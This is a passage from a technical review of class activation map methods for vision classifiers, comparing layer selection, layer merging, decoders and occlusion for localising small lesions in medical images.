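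Choosing a layer by how its heatmap looks can also hide a faulty model. Suppose a classifier recognises a pneumothorax by the chest tube used to treat it. A researcher who expects to see the trapped air highlighted may reject a faithful map of the tube and move to a layer whose noisy map happens to overlap the air. The published heatmap would then be misleading evidence that the classifier detects the air.

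The same doubt applies to the choice of network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares heatmaps of defects on silicon wafers. Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional networks contained almost no information about where the defects were. A small vision transformer, explained with a method that follows its attention through the layers, gave more convincing maps, but its classification score was about 10 percentage points lower. The researchers ask whether the transformer's maps are faithful to these weaker decisions or "merely prettier".

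A safer procedure is to choose the layer on one set of annotated images and report results on another. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did this for their own method, selecting layers on 744 tumour slices and 596 photographs that they kept out of their results. They ranked the options by an average of lift, pointing game and IoU, then left the settings unchanged.

They also limited the candidates to the deepest layer at each grid size. A typical network changes its grid size only a few times, so this leaves few candidates and less chance that one scores well by luck. The blood cell results support this rule, since the deeper of the two blocks with a 4 by 4 grid did better.

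Maps from the chosen layer should then localise the targets in the second set better than chance. A uniform map is the easiest baseline. If the targets tend to lie in the same place, a stricter baseline is a fixed map of their usual position, like the average mask that Arun and colleagues used for chest X-rays.

Using annotated images to choose the layer still favours maps that match the annotator's outlines, even if the classifier relies on something else. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only images where removing the lesion clearly lowers the class score, because any map that misses the lesion in those images is known to be wrong.

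## Can combining layers recover small targets?

Researchers can merge heatmaps from several layers instead of choosing one. A final-layer map has class-specific channels but a coarse grid. An earlier map has a finer grid but also marks edges and textures unrelated to the class. If the two maps are wrong in different ways, the merged map can still be right. The table gives the brightness of three places in an imaginary scan.

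| | Lesion | Tissue beside the lesion | Distant edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer map | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Earlier map | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average of the two | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Higher of the two | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neither map peaks on the lesion, but their average does, because the lesion is the only place that is fairly bright in both. Taking the higher value at each place doesn't work here, since it keeps both false peaks. Averaging also fails if the earlier map is poor. If that map's value at the lesion were only 0.2, the average there would be 0.5, less than the 0.6 for the tissue beside it.

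### Merging ordinary Grad-CAM maps

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, compute a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer, enlarge all the maps to the finest grid and add them up with one weight per layer. A layer's importance score $\Gamma_l$ is the average of its channel weights, or zero if that average is negative. A few layers can have much higher scores than the rest, so the method caps all scores at a percentile *p* that the user chooses. Statisticians call this Winsorising. If *T* is the cap, a layer with a positive score gets the weight

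$$w_l = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(\Gamma_l, T) - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}},$$

where $\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest positive scores before capping. Layers with a score of zero drop out.

Suppose five layers have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30. Without a cap, the last layer has a weight of 1, which is 63% of the total weight. With a cap at the 75th percentile, which is 4, its weight falls to 0.19, or 25% of the total. At *p* = 0, every layer with a positive score has a weight of 0.1, so the result is a plain average of those layers.

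Wall and colleagues report a mean IoU of 46.8% on PASCAL VOC photographs with DenseNet-121, compared with 39.0% for final-layer Grad-CAM. But for each image they used the percentile that gave the best match with the annotation, to simulate a user who adjusts the setting, and a real user would not have the annotation. They also tested fixed percentiles, and repeated the experiment on PolypGen, which contains colonoscopy images with outlined polyps. The table gives the mean IoU for correctly classified images.

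| Map | Photographs | Polyps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Plain average of all layers | 42.8% | 26.5% |
| Plain average of layers with positive scores (*p* = 0) | 44.2% | 32.5% |
| Weighted by score, no cap (*p* = 100) | 44.3% | 34.4% |
| Best single percentile for all images | 44.5% | 34.8% |
| Best percentile for each image | 46.8% | 36.7% |

With one percentile for all images, the method improves on the final layer by at most 5.5 points on photographs and 3.5 on polyps. The cap adds only 0.2 points on photographs and 0.4 on polyps. Leaving out layers with negative scores helps more, especially on polyps, where it raises the plain average's score by 6 points.

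Averaging maps gives much of the gain even without finer grids. In the standard DenseNet-121, all layers in the last block share one 7 by 7 grid. A plain average over that block alone reached 42.5% on photographs, almost as much as the average over the whole network. On polyps it reached 34.1%, compared with 26.5% for all layers. Averaging several maps on the same grid probably cancels some of their errors, but it can't show where a lesion lies within a cell.

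DenseNet-121 was also a favourable case for combining layers. In the other five networks that Wall and colleagues tested on photographs, the plain average of all layers scored below the final layer. With EfficientNet-B0, the score fell from 39.8% at the final layer to 28.0% with the average, and even Winsor-CAM with the best percentile for each image reached only 39.1%. Merging can still help a network whose final map is nearly useless. On polyps, ResNet-50 scored 8.1% at the final layer and 26.6% with the plain average.

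None of these results are broken down by target size, so they say little about small findings.

### LayerCAM: a positive weight for every cell

Winsor-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per channel, which in an early layer can't separate the target from similar patterns elsewhere in the image.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, therefore gave every cell its own weight. They wanted reliable maps from several layers, so that they could combine the rough location from deep layers with the fine detail from early ones. A cell's weight in a channel is its gradient if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

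$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big)\, A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that LayerCAM is HiResCAM with an extra ReLU on the gradients. In the earlier example of 16 cells, LayerCAM gives the lesion 16 and each healthy cell 0.3, whereas Grad-CAM made the healthy cells brighter than the lesion. HiResCAM gave each healthy cell −0.2 because each slightly lowered the score.

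LayerCAM ignores negative gradients, which can keep a small lesion visible. In the earlier example, healthy tissue's −3 outweighed a lesion's 2 in the same cell. If the −3 comes from negative gradients, LayerCAM leaves it out. But LayerCAM ignores negative gradients in every cell, so it can also highlight cells that lowered the score overall. Its values also no longer add up to the score, and in the 16-cell example they total 20.5 when the score is 13.

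Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured how well such maps perform in early layers. Using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and VGG-16 with batch normalisation, they blurred the half of each picture that the map ranked lowest and recorded the average drop in class probability, where a smaller drop is better.

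| Method | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 72.9% | 83.8% |
| Score-CAM | 32.6% | 51.2% | 57.1% |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 18.7% | 19.6% | 19.7% |

Position-wise weights prevented most of Grad-CAM's collapse, although LayerCAM still got worse on finer grids. Qiu and colleagues blame shattered gradients for the decline.

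The last row is their own method, which starts from the final layer's weighted channels and passes each cell's value back, one layer at a time, to the cells that contributed positively to it. It does not apply new gradients to an early layer. The map gets finer at each step and keeps the final layer's class information. However, it also keeps the final layer's mistakes, so if Grad-CAM gives a lesion's cell a low value there, no later step can restore it.

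### Zoom-CAM, FullGrad and Poly-CAM

*Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) also uses position-wise gradient weights. It computes a map at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, rescales each map from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value across the maps at each position. Shi and colleagues preferred this to averaging because averaged maps looked too smooth. However, each layer's peak reaches full brightness in the merged map even if it is only noise, which is the drawback given in the table of three places.

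On ImageNet, Zoom-CAM lowered the localisation error for the network's top answer from Grad-CAM's 61.95% to 59.11%. Both methods explained the same classifier, which mislabelled 31.87% of the pictures, so the share of correctly labelled pictures with a correct box rose from about 56% to 60%. Part of this gain could come from the thresholds used to draw the boxes, which were 25% of the maximum for Zoom-CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM. The final layer contributed most, and adding the layer before it brought much of the improvement. In VGG-16 those two layers have grids of the same size, so finer resolution explains little of that improvement.

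FullGrad, by Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, merges layers for another reason. Most filters add a constant, called a bias, to every sum they compute, and normalisation layers add constants too. Input times gradient ignores these constants. In a ReLU network with input values $x_i$ and biases $b_j$, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that

$$y = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b_j},$$

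so the two sums together account for the whole score. This deals with saturation. In the earlier example $y = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, an activation of 3 gives a score of 1 but has a gradient of 0. The bias inside the ReLU is −1 and its gradient is also −1, so their product is 1, the entire score.

A filter applies its bias at every position, so the bias terms of each channel form a grid that FullGrad can enlarge and add to the others. Before adding the grids, FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each grid from 0 to 1. The map therefore doesn't add up to the score, and evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. A channel that hardly matters can become as bright as a decisive one. In the tests by Wall and colleagues, FullGrad had a higher IoU than final-layer Grad-CAM on photographs (43.3% against 39.0%) but a slightly lower one on polyps (30.9% against 31.3%).

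Poly-CAM likewise combines earlier and later layers into a high-resolution map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues object that none of these methods gives a rule for choosing the layers, and that using every layer mixes in many that are redundant or irrelevant.

### SVD-Fusion CAM

The method that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose merges only two layers, the deepest and one with a finer grid. They use the number of cells a target fills to judge whether the finer grid is needed. At each layer, the method arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per channel. Singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

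$$G = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $u_i$ has one value per cell and describes where the pattern is strong. Each $v_i$ has one value per channel, and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's overall strength. The method adds up the first few patterns and uses the result as weights, so every cell of every channel has its own weight. It then multiplies the activations by these weights, sums over the channels and applies a ReLU, as HiResCAM does. In the 16-cell example, the first pattern alone gives 16 for the lesion and about −0.5 for each healthy cell.

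The method merges the layers by rescaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, enlarging them and taking a weighted average. The researchers used separate images to choose the number of patterns and the weights. For the brain scans, they chose three patterns and equal weights for the 30 by 30 and 8 by 8 grids. For the photographs, they chose one pattern and gave the finer grid a third of the weight.

Keeping the spatial part of each pattern also avoids a sign ambiguity. The decomposition determines $u_i$ and $v_i$ only up to a sign, because reversing the signs of both leaves their product unchanged. A version that used $v_1$ alone as channel weights had the wrong sign in every brain scan, and its peak hit the tumour in only 0.9% of them. Correcting the sign raised this to 22.2%, while the full method at the same layer reached 25.8%.

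### Merging helped only with position-wise weights

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the weights or the extra layer by merging the same two layers using SVD-Grad-CAM. This method cleans up the gradients but then reduces them to one weight per channel.

| Weights | Layers | Pointing game, scans | Median lift, scans | Pointing game, photographs | Median lift, photographs |
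|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | Deepest | 20.5% | 1.63 | 90.0% | 1.54 |
| One per channel | Both | 18.7% | 1.47 | 90.5% | 1.46 |
| Position-wise | Deepest | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% | 1.72 |
| Position-wise | Both | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% | 1.71 |

On the scans, adding the finer layer lowered the pointing game score by 1.8 points when each channel had a single weight, but raised it by 17.5 points when the weights varied by position. The researchers explain that averaging two vague maps produces an even vaguer one, whereas two sharp maps reinforce each other where they agree. This explanation fits the arithmetic at the start of the section and the mostly poor results from averaging ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

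The researchers chose the layers and their weights for the position-wise method, so SVD-Grad-CAM might have done better with other settings. They also did not merge the two layers with HiResCAM or LayerCAM, so the decomposition may not be necessary, although position-wise weights seem to be. Without a score for the 30 by 30 layer alone, we can't tell how much the deepest layer still contributes.

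Even the best version put the heatmap's brightest point outside the tumour in 56.7% of the 859 scans. Most of the misses were gliomas and pituitary tumours. In the median scan, only 4.8% of the heatmap's mass lay inside the tumour, compared with 3.4% for Grad-CAM.

### Scrambling the classifier

A map can also locate more lesions without explaining the classifier any better. A tumour is often brighter than its surroundings or has a visible edge, so a method that highlights bright or sharply outlined areas will sometimes find it without using anything the network learned. The weight-randomisation test, which Arun and colleagues applied to chest X-rays, checks for this by replacing trained weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same even though the network can no longer classify anything, the map can't be explaining the classification.

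Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test on 60 brain scans with five sets of random numbers. They first scrambled only the classifier at the end of the network, then progressively earlier layers as well. The table shows the absolute rank correlation between the original map and the map produced after scrambling only the classifier.

| Method | Correlation after scrambling the classifier | Pointing game, scans |
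|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 23.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 19.9% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, both layers | 0.28 | 43.3% |
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 25.4% |

Eigen-CAM displays the strongest pattern in the activations and uses no gradients, so its maps don't depend on the class and its perfect correlation is expected. LayerCAM does use gradients, but its maps hardly changed. It also had the highest pointing game score of the existing methods, so the sharper peaks probably came largely from the structure of the image.

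LayerCAM's restriction to positive weights probably explains this. With random weights of both signs, some channels add to the map and others subtract from it, so each new set of weights gives a different map. When all the weights are positive, no channel subtracts, so places where many channels are active stay bright almost regardless of the weights.

Cai criticises LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ more broadly for often confusing localisation with explanation. Cai suggests testing a method by generating the map for a class that isn't in the picture, such as an orchid when the picture shows a cat and a dog. A good method should not highlight the animals.

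The result may not apply to LayerCAM when it merges several layers, as Jiang and colleagues designed it to do. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran every existing method on the deepest layer for a fair comparison. Earlier layers have more varied gradients, and nobody seems to have repeated this test on the merged map. That map might do better, or it might follow the image even more closely, since early channels respond to edges and brightness.

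Because the test ignores the sign, even unrelated maps score above zero, so Grad-CAM's 0.33 does not mean that a third of its map is independent of the classifier. Two random 8 by 8 grids would average about 0.1, and two smooth maps of the same head would probably score higher. The methods at the bottom of the table score too close together to rank by this test. When the researchers also scrambled earlier layers, the scores varied so much between sets of random numbers that the researchers drew no conclusion about whether merging makes a map more or less dependent on the network.

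### What the sharper map costs

In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels from an image, from the highest heatmap value to the lowest, and track the class score. If the map marks what the network used, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

| Map of the brain scans | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
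|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, deepest layer | 0.453 | 0.845 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, both layers | 0.510 | 0.847 |

Merging clearly worsened the deletion score and barely changed the insertion score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. They also consider deletion unreliable on brain scans, because a scan with missing tissue is unlike anything the network was trained on. On photographs, merging did not worsen the deletion score. Both arguments are plausible, but the test can't rule out that the merged map is less faithful. The method discards much of the information in the gradients, and at the 30 by 30 layer the three patterns it keeps account for only about 32% of the gradients' sum of squares.

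For large targets, the extra layer helps little and can do some harm. Across all the photographs, the merged map had an IoU of 26.1%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary Grad-CAM, whose broad patches cover more of a large object. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the merged map did better, at 33.3% compared with 28.5%. These figures come from keeping every pixel above half the map's maximum. At a cut-off of 70%, Grad-CAM did better even on the small objects, because only a tiny area around the merged map's peak remained.

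Merging layers adds little computing time. The merged map took 944 milliseconds per scan, about 3% more than Grad-CAM, while Score-CAM took roughly eight times as long.

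## Can a finer network or a pixel-level method place small findings?

Merging layers can only use what the trained network has already computed. Researchers can instead build a network whose final layer has a finer grid, or use a method that gives every pixel its own value.

### Ways to get a finer grid

The simplest change is to use a larger input image. Doubling its width and height also doubles the width and height of the final grid, but every convolutional layer then needs about four times as much computation.

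Removing a stride of 2 also doubles the width and height of the final grid. Only the layers after the change need more computation, again about four times as much. However, their filters now span half as much of the picture, so each cell receives less context.

Dilated filters restore the context by leaving gaps between the filter's numbers. With gaps of one cell, a 3 by 3 filter spans 5 by 5 cells but still has nine numbers. On the doubled grid, it combines the same cells that the ordinary filter combined on the coarse grid, so a trained network can keep its filters. Except near the borders, the old cells keep their values, and the new cells between them hold what the network would have computed for a slightly shifted picture. But the receptive fields are as wide as before, so neighbouring cells depend on nearly the same pixels.

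A decoder is a set of extra layers added after the network's final layer. It enlarges the final layer's grid in steps, and at each step it adds activations from the earlier layer whose grid is the same size. These extra layers need training.

### Retinal lesions with two strides removed

Gondal, Köhler and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of a finer grid in *Weakly-Supervised Localization of Diabetic Retinopathy Lesions in Retinal Fundus Images*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and its signs are often tiny and scattered. The researchers removed the strides from two layers of a classifier, which gave a final grid of 32 by 32 for images 512 pixels wide. They also replaced the fully connected layers with the CAM ending.

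The network was trained only on whether each eye needed referral. On 89 images from another collection, it separated diseased from healthy eyes with an AUROC of 0.954. The table shows how many of the outlined lesions its heatmaps found, first when the highlighted region had to cover at least half of the lesion and then when it had to overlap the lesion by only one pixel.

| Lesion | Half of the lesion covered | One pixel shared |
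|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 72% | 91% |
| Soft exudates (pale, blurred patches) | 71% | 89% |
| Hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 47% | 87% |
| Small red dots | 21% | 52% |

There were about two false detections per image under the stricter rule and 1.5 under the looser one. The red dots were often only one or two pixels wide, while a cell was 16 pixels wide, so even a dot two pixels wide filled 1/64 of a cell. Gondal and colleagues suspect that the grid was too coarse and that the network lost information about the dots on the way to the final layer. A finer map cannot restore that lost information.

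The finer grid slowed training significantly, so Gondal and colleagues added batch normalisation to speed it up. Removing the fully connected layers lowered classification accuracy. They report that their changes improved localisation but give no score for the network with its original strides, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### A decoder for chest X-rays

Preechakul, Sriswasdi and colleagues measured the gain directly in *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020). Their network, PYLON, adds a decoder to ResNet-50. A journal article, *Improved image classification explainability with high-accuracy heatmaps*, followed in 2022.

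For an input 256 pixels wide, ResNet-50 has a final grid of 8 by 8. PYLON's decoder doubles its width and height three times, to 64 by 64. It then produces one map per finding and uses the highest value in each map as the class score:

$$y^c = \max_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The brightest cell determines the score, although its value can depend on distant pixels. Only that cell has a non-zero gradient, so HiResCAM would highlight only that cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so it gives the same map as CAM, apart from scaling and the ReLU.

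Preechakul and colleagues trained networks on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, using only whole-image labels, and tested the heatmaps on 880 X-rays with boxes around eight kinds of finding. They also tested grids of intermediate size by varying the number of enlargement steps. The percentages below are pointing game scores. The cell counts assume that a nodule covers 0.5% of the image, the average in this dataset.

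| Grid | Cells filled by a nodule | Nodules | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 (no decoder) | 0.3 | 7% | 45% |
| 16 × 16 | 1.3 | 14% | 53% |
| 32 × 32 | 5.1 | 41% | 60% |
| 64 × 64 | 20 | 46% | 62% |

The nodule score rose most between 1.3 and 5.1 cells, which fits the four-cell rule of thumb better than most of the evidence so far. Enlarged hearts, the largest finding, already scored 100% without a decoder. Classification hardly changed, with an average AUROC of 0.82 with and without the decoder.

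A related master's thesis, *Redesigning Weakly Supervised Localization Architectures for Medical Images* (Preechakul, 2020), also doubled the input width to 512 pixels. In these new training runs, the score for nodules rose from 9% to 19% without a decoder and from 48% to 55% with one. The larger input gave the plain network a 16 by 16 grid, and its 19% is close to the 14% that PYLON reached on a grid of that size.

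PYLON needed a large training set. On a collection of 15,000 X-rays, it raised the average pointing game score only from 29% to 37%. Training it first on the larger collection, then adapting the decoder before the rest of the network, raised the score to 55%.

### Fine grids that still gave bad maps

Preechakul and colleagues first tried ready-made decoders from segmentation, the task of outlining objects pixel by pixel. Segmentation networks normally learn from outlines that show where each object is. When trained with only whole-image labels, some of these networks classified well but produced useless heatmaps.

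FPN highlighted only the borders of the X-rays and averaged 8% in the pointing game. Replacing its group normalisation, which rescales channels in groups, with batch normalisation raised the average to 52%, though the researchers could not explain why. Even then, FPN found only 12% of nodules, although its grid was as fine as PYLON's.

Another decoder, PAN, averages each channel over the whole image and passes the result back to every cell. Evidence from a nodule can then influence the score through cells far away from it. PAN's pointing game score averaged 37% and varied widely between training runs. Without the averaging it rose to 57%, and PYLON is a further development of this version. (Average pooling at the very end of a classifier is less harmful, because nothing returns to the grid afterwards.)

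The same change helped less clearly in DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that relies on dilated filters. It raised the average from 35% to 41% in the 2020 article, but the thesis reports 45% with the averaging and 44% without it. DeepLabV3+ also took so much computation to train that the article reports only three runs, compared with five for the other networks.

A fine grid therefore helps only if the network keeps evidence near its original position in the image, and a good classification score doesn't show whether the network does this.

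### Recent networks with finer grids

Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, describe a commercial system that combines a decoder with an input 1,024 pixels wide. They trained it on most of 874,858 chest X-rays, again using only whole-image labels. Its average AUROC was 0.994 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.970 across 13 hospitals.

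In the study by Chamveha and colleagues, the system's heatmaps covered 85% of the average nodule, but only 13% of the highlighted area lay on the nodule. They attribute this to the heatmap's fixed scale, which inevitably makes it spread beyond a small lesion. They also report that the system correctly located 83% of nodules at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is inconsistent with the 13%. IoU cannot exceed the share of the highlighted area that lies on the nodule, so if that share averages 13%, at most about 26% of nodules can reach an IoU of 0.5.

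On 4,549 X-rays, the heatmaps fully matched radiologists' annotations in 17% of cases. In another 61%, they covered every lesion but also highlighted other areas. The study doesn't include a version without the decoder, so it doesn't show how much the finer grid helped. Three of the six researchers work for Perceptra, which develops the system.

Karimpour, Taghinezhad and colleagues (2025), in *A computer‐aided diagnosis (CAD) system based on convolutional neural networks*, designed their lung cancer network with limited downsampling so that its final layer would keep enough detail for useful Grad-CAM heatmaps.

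If a hospital uses an ordinary ResNet-50 and a researcher trains a version with a decoder to get sharper heatmaps, those heatmaps explain the new network, not the one the hospital uses. The two networks may use different evidence even if they have the same AUROC, so the sharper heatmaps could fail to reveal a shortcut in the original network. The safest solution is for the hospital to use the new network for diagnosis too.

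### Vision transformers

Vision transformers of the kind described earlier keep the same grid of patches in every layer, so a map from the last layer is as fine as one from the first. Smaller patches give a finer grid but require much more computation. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches, and because attention compares every patch with every other, the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold.

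Grad-CAM can treat each patch as a cell and each position in the patch's list of numbers as a channel. Many transformers have a class token, an extra list that belongs to no patch and collects information for the classification. If the classifier uses only this token, the patch values at the end of the network cannot affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM then has to use patch values from before the last attention step.

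Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on DINOv2, which divided their images into 16 by 16 patches. They compared the maps with outlined lesions in 49 retinal photographs that the model had correctly classified as diseased. The map's peak fell on a lesion of any kind in six images with Grad-CAM and in eight with HiResCAM. It fell on a microaneurysm in no images with Grad-CAM and in one with HiResCAM.

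The small input size may have been a bigger problem than the grid. Verma and colleagues shrank every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The dots that Gondal and colleagues found to be one or two pixels wide at 512 pixels would then be less than one pixel wide, so part of the lesion evidence may have been missing from the input. Verma and colleagues also tested only the last block of layers, so their results don't show whether less mixing between patches would have helped.

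Mixing can also put information about the whole image into some background patches, as Bolya and colleagues found in their transformer. If the classifier uses this information, Grad-CAM can correctly give such a patch a high value even though the background there is irrelevant. HiResCAM doesn't solve this, because the patch's activations do affect the score.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues recognised that their Grad-CAM maps lacked fine detail, so they developed Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation map shows fine detail but is nearly the same for "cat" and "dog", so the method relies on the coarser Grad-CAM map to distinguish them. In a photograph of both animals, the combined map for "tiger cat" showed the cat's stripes and ears and left out the dog.

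Multiplying a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map cannot recover a lesion that Grad-CAM has missed. Suppose Grad-CAM gives a lesion 0.1 and a nearby blood vessel 0.9, while guided backpropagation gives the lesion 1.0 and the vessel 0.4. The products are 0.1 and 0.36, so the combined map shows a sharp outline of the vessel, and this fine detail can make the error more convincing.

The detail may also have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM maps changed little when they randomised the weights in a network's later layers, whereas plain Grad-CAM maps did change. The fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM maps come from guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges in the image whatever the later layers compute. Preechakul cites the same work as a reason to doubt gradient-based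 pixel maps more generally.

Other pixel-level methods can do better, as SmoothGrad did on the brain scans, though not on photographs.

### Occlusion

Occlusion doesn't use the network's grid at all. The size of the mask determines how much detail the map can show, and smaller masks need more forward passes. If a square mask of width *m* moves in steps of *s* across an image of width *W*, covering the image takes about

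$$\left(\frac{W-m}{s} + 1\right)^2$$

passes. A 16-pixel mask moved by its own width needs 196 passes for a 224-pixel image and 4,096 for a 1,024-pixel one. A 4-pixel mask needs 3,136 even for the smaller image. *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray*, a review, also warns that large images and small masks make occlusion expensive.

More passes don't guarantee a better map. An 8-pixel mask hides only a quarter of a 16-pixel nodule, and the visible part may be enough to keep the score high. A 32-pixel mask hides the whole nodule, but the score then drops at many mask positions, which blurs the location. Scattered findings are harder still, because hiding one of twenty specks of calcium leaves nineteen visible, and the score may barely change.

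Occlusion needs only the network's output, however, so it works for transformers and for commercial systems that don't give users access to their gradients.

### What each option requires

| Option | Retraining | Access to gradients | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input | Usually | For Grad-CAM | About four times as much for twice the width |
| Fewer strides | Usually | Not with the CAM ending | About four times as much in later layers for each stride of 2 removed |
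| Dilated filters | Can keep trained filters | Not with the CAM ending | Similar to removing strides |
| Decoder, as in PYLON | Yes | No | One pass with a small addition |
| Smaller transformer patches | Yes | For Grad-CAM | Sixteen times as many patch comparisons for half the width |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | One forward pass and two backward passes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | 20 forward and backward passes in the brain study |
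| Occlusion | No | No | Hundreds or thousands of forward passes |

All of these options also need annotated images to check whether the maps find the target, though far fewer than training requires. Preechakul and colleagues used 880 X-rays with boxes to test networks trained on tens of thousands without boxes. A very small test set can reveal a complete failure but not a modest improvement. With 49 photographs, Verma and colleagues could not tell whether HiResCAM's hit rate of 16% was a real improvement over Grad-CAM's 12%.
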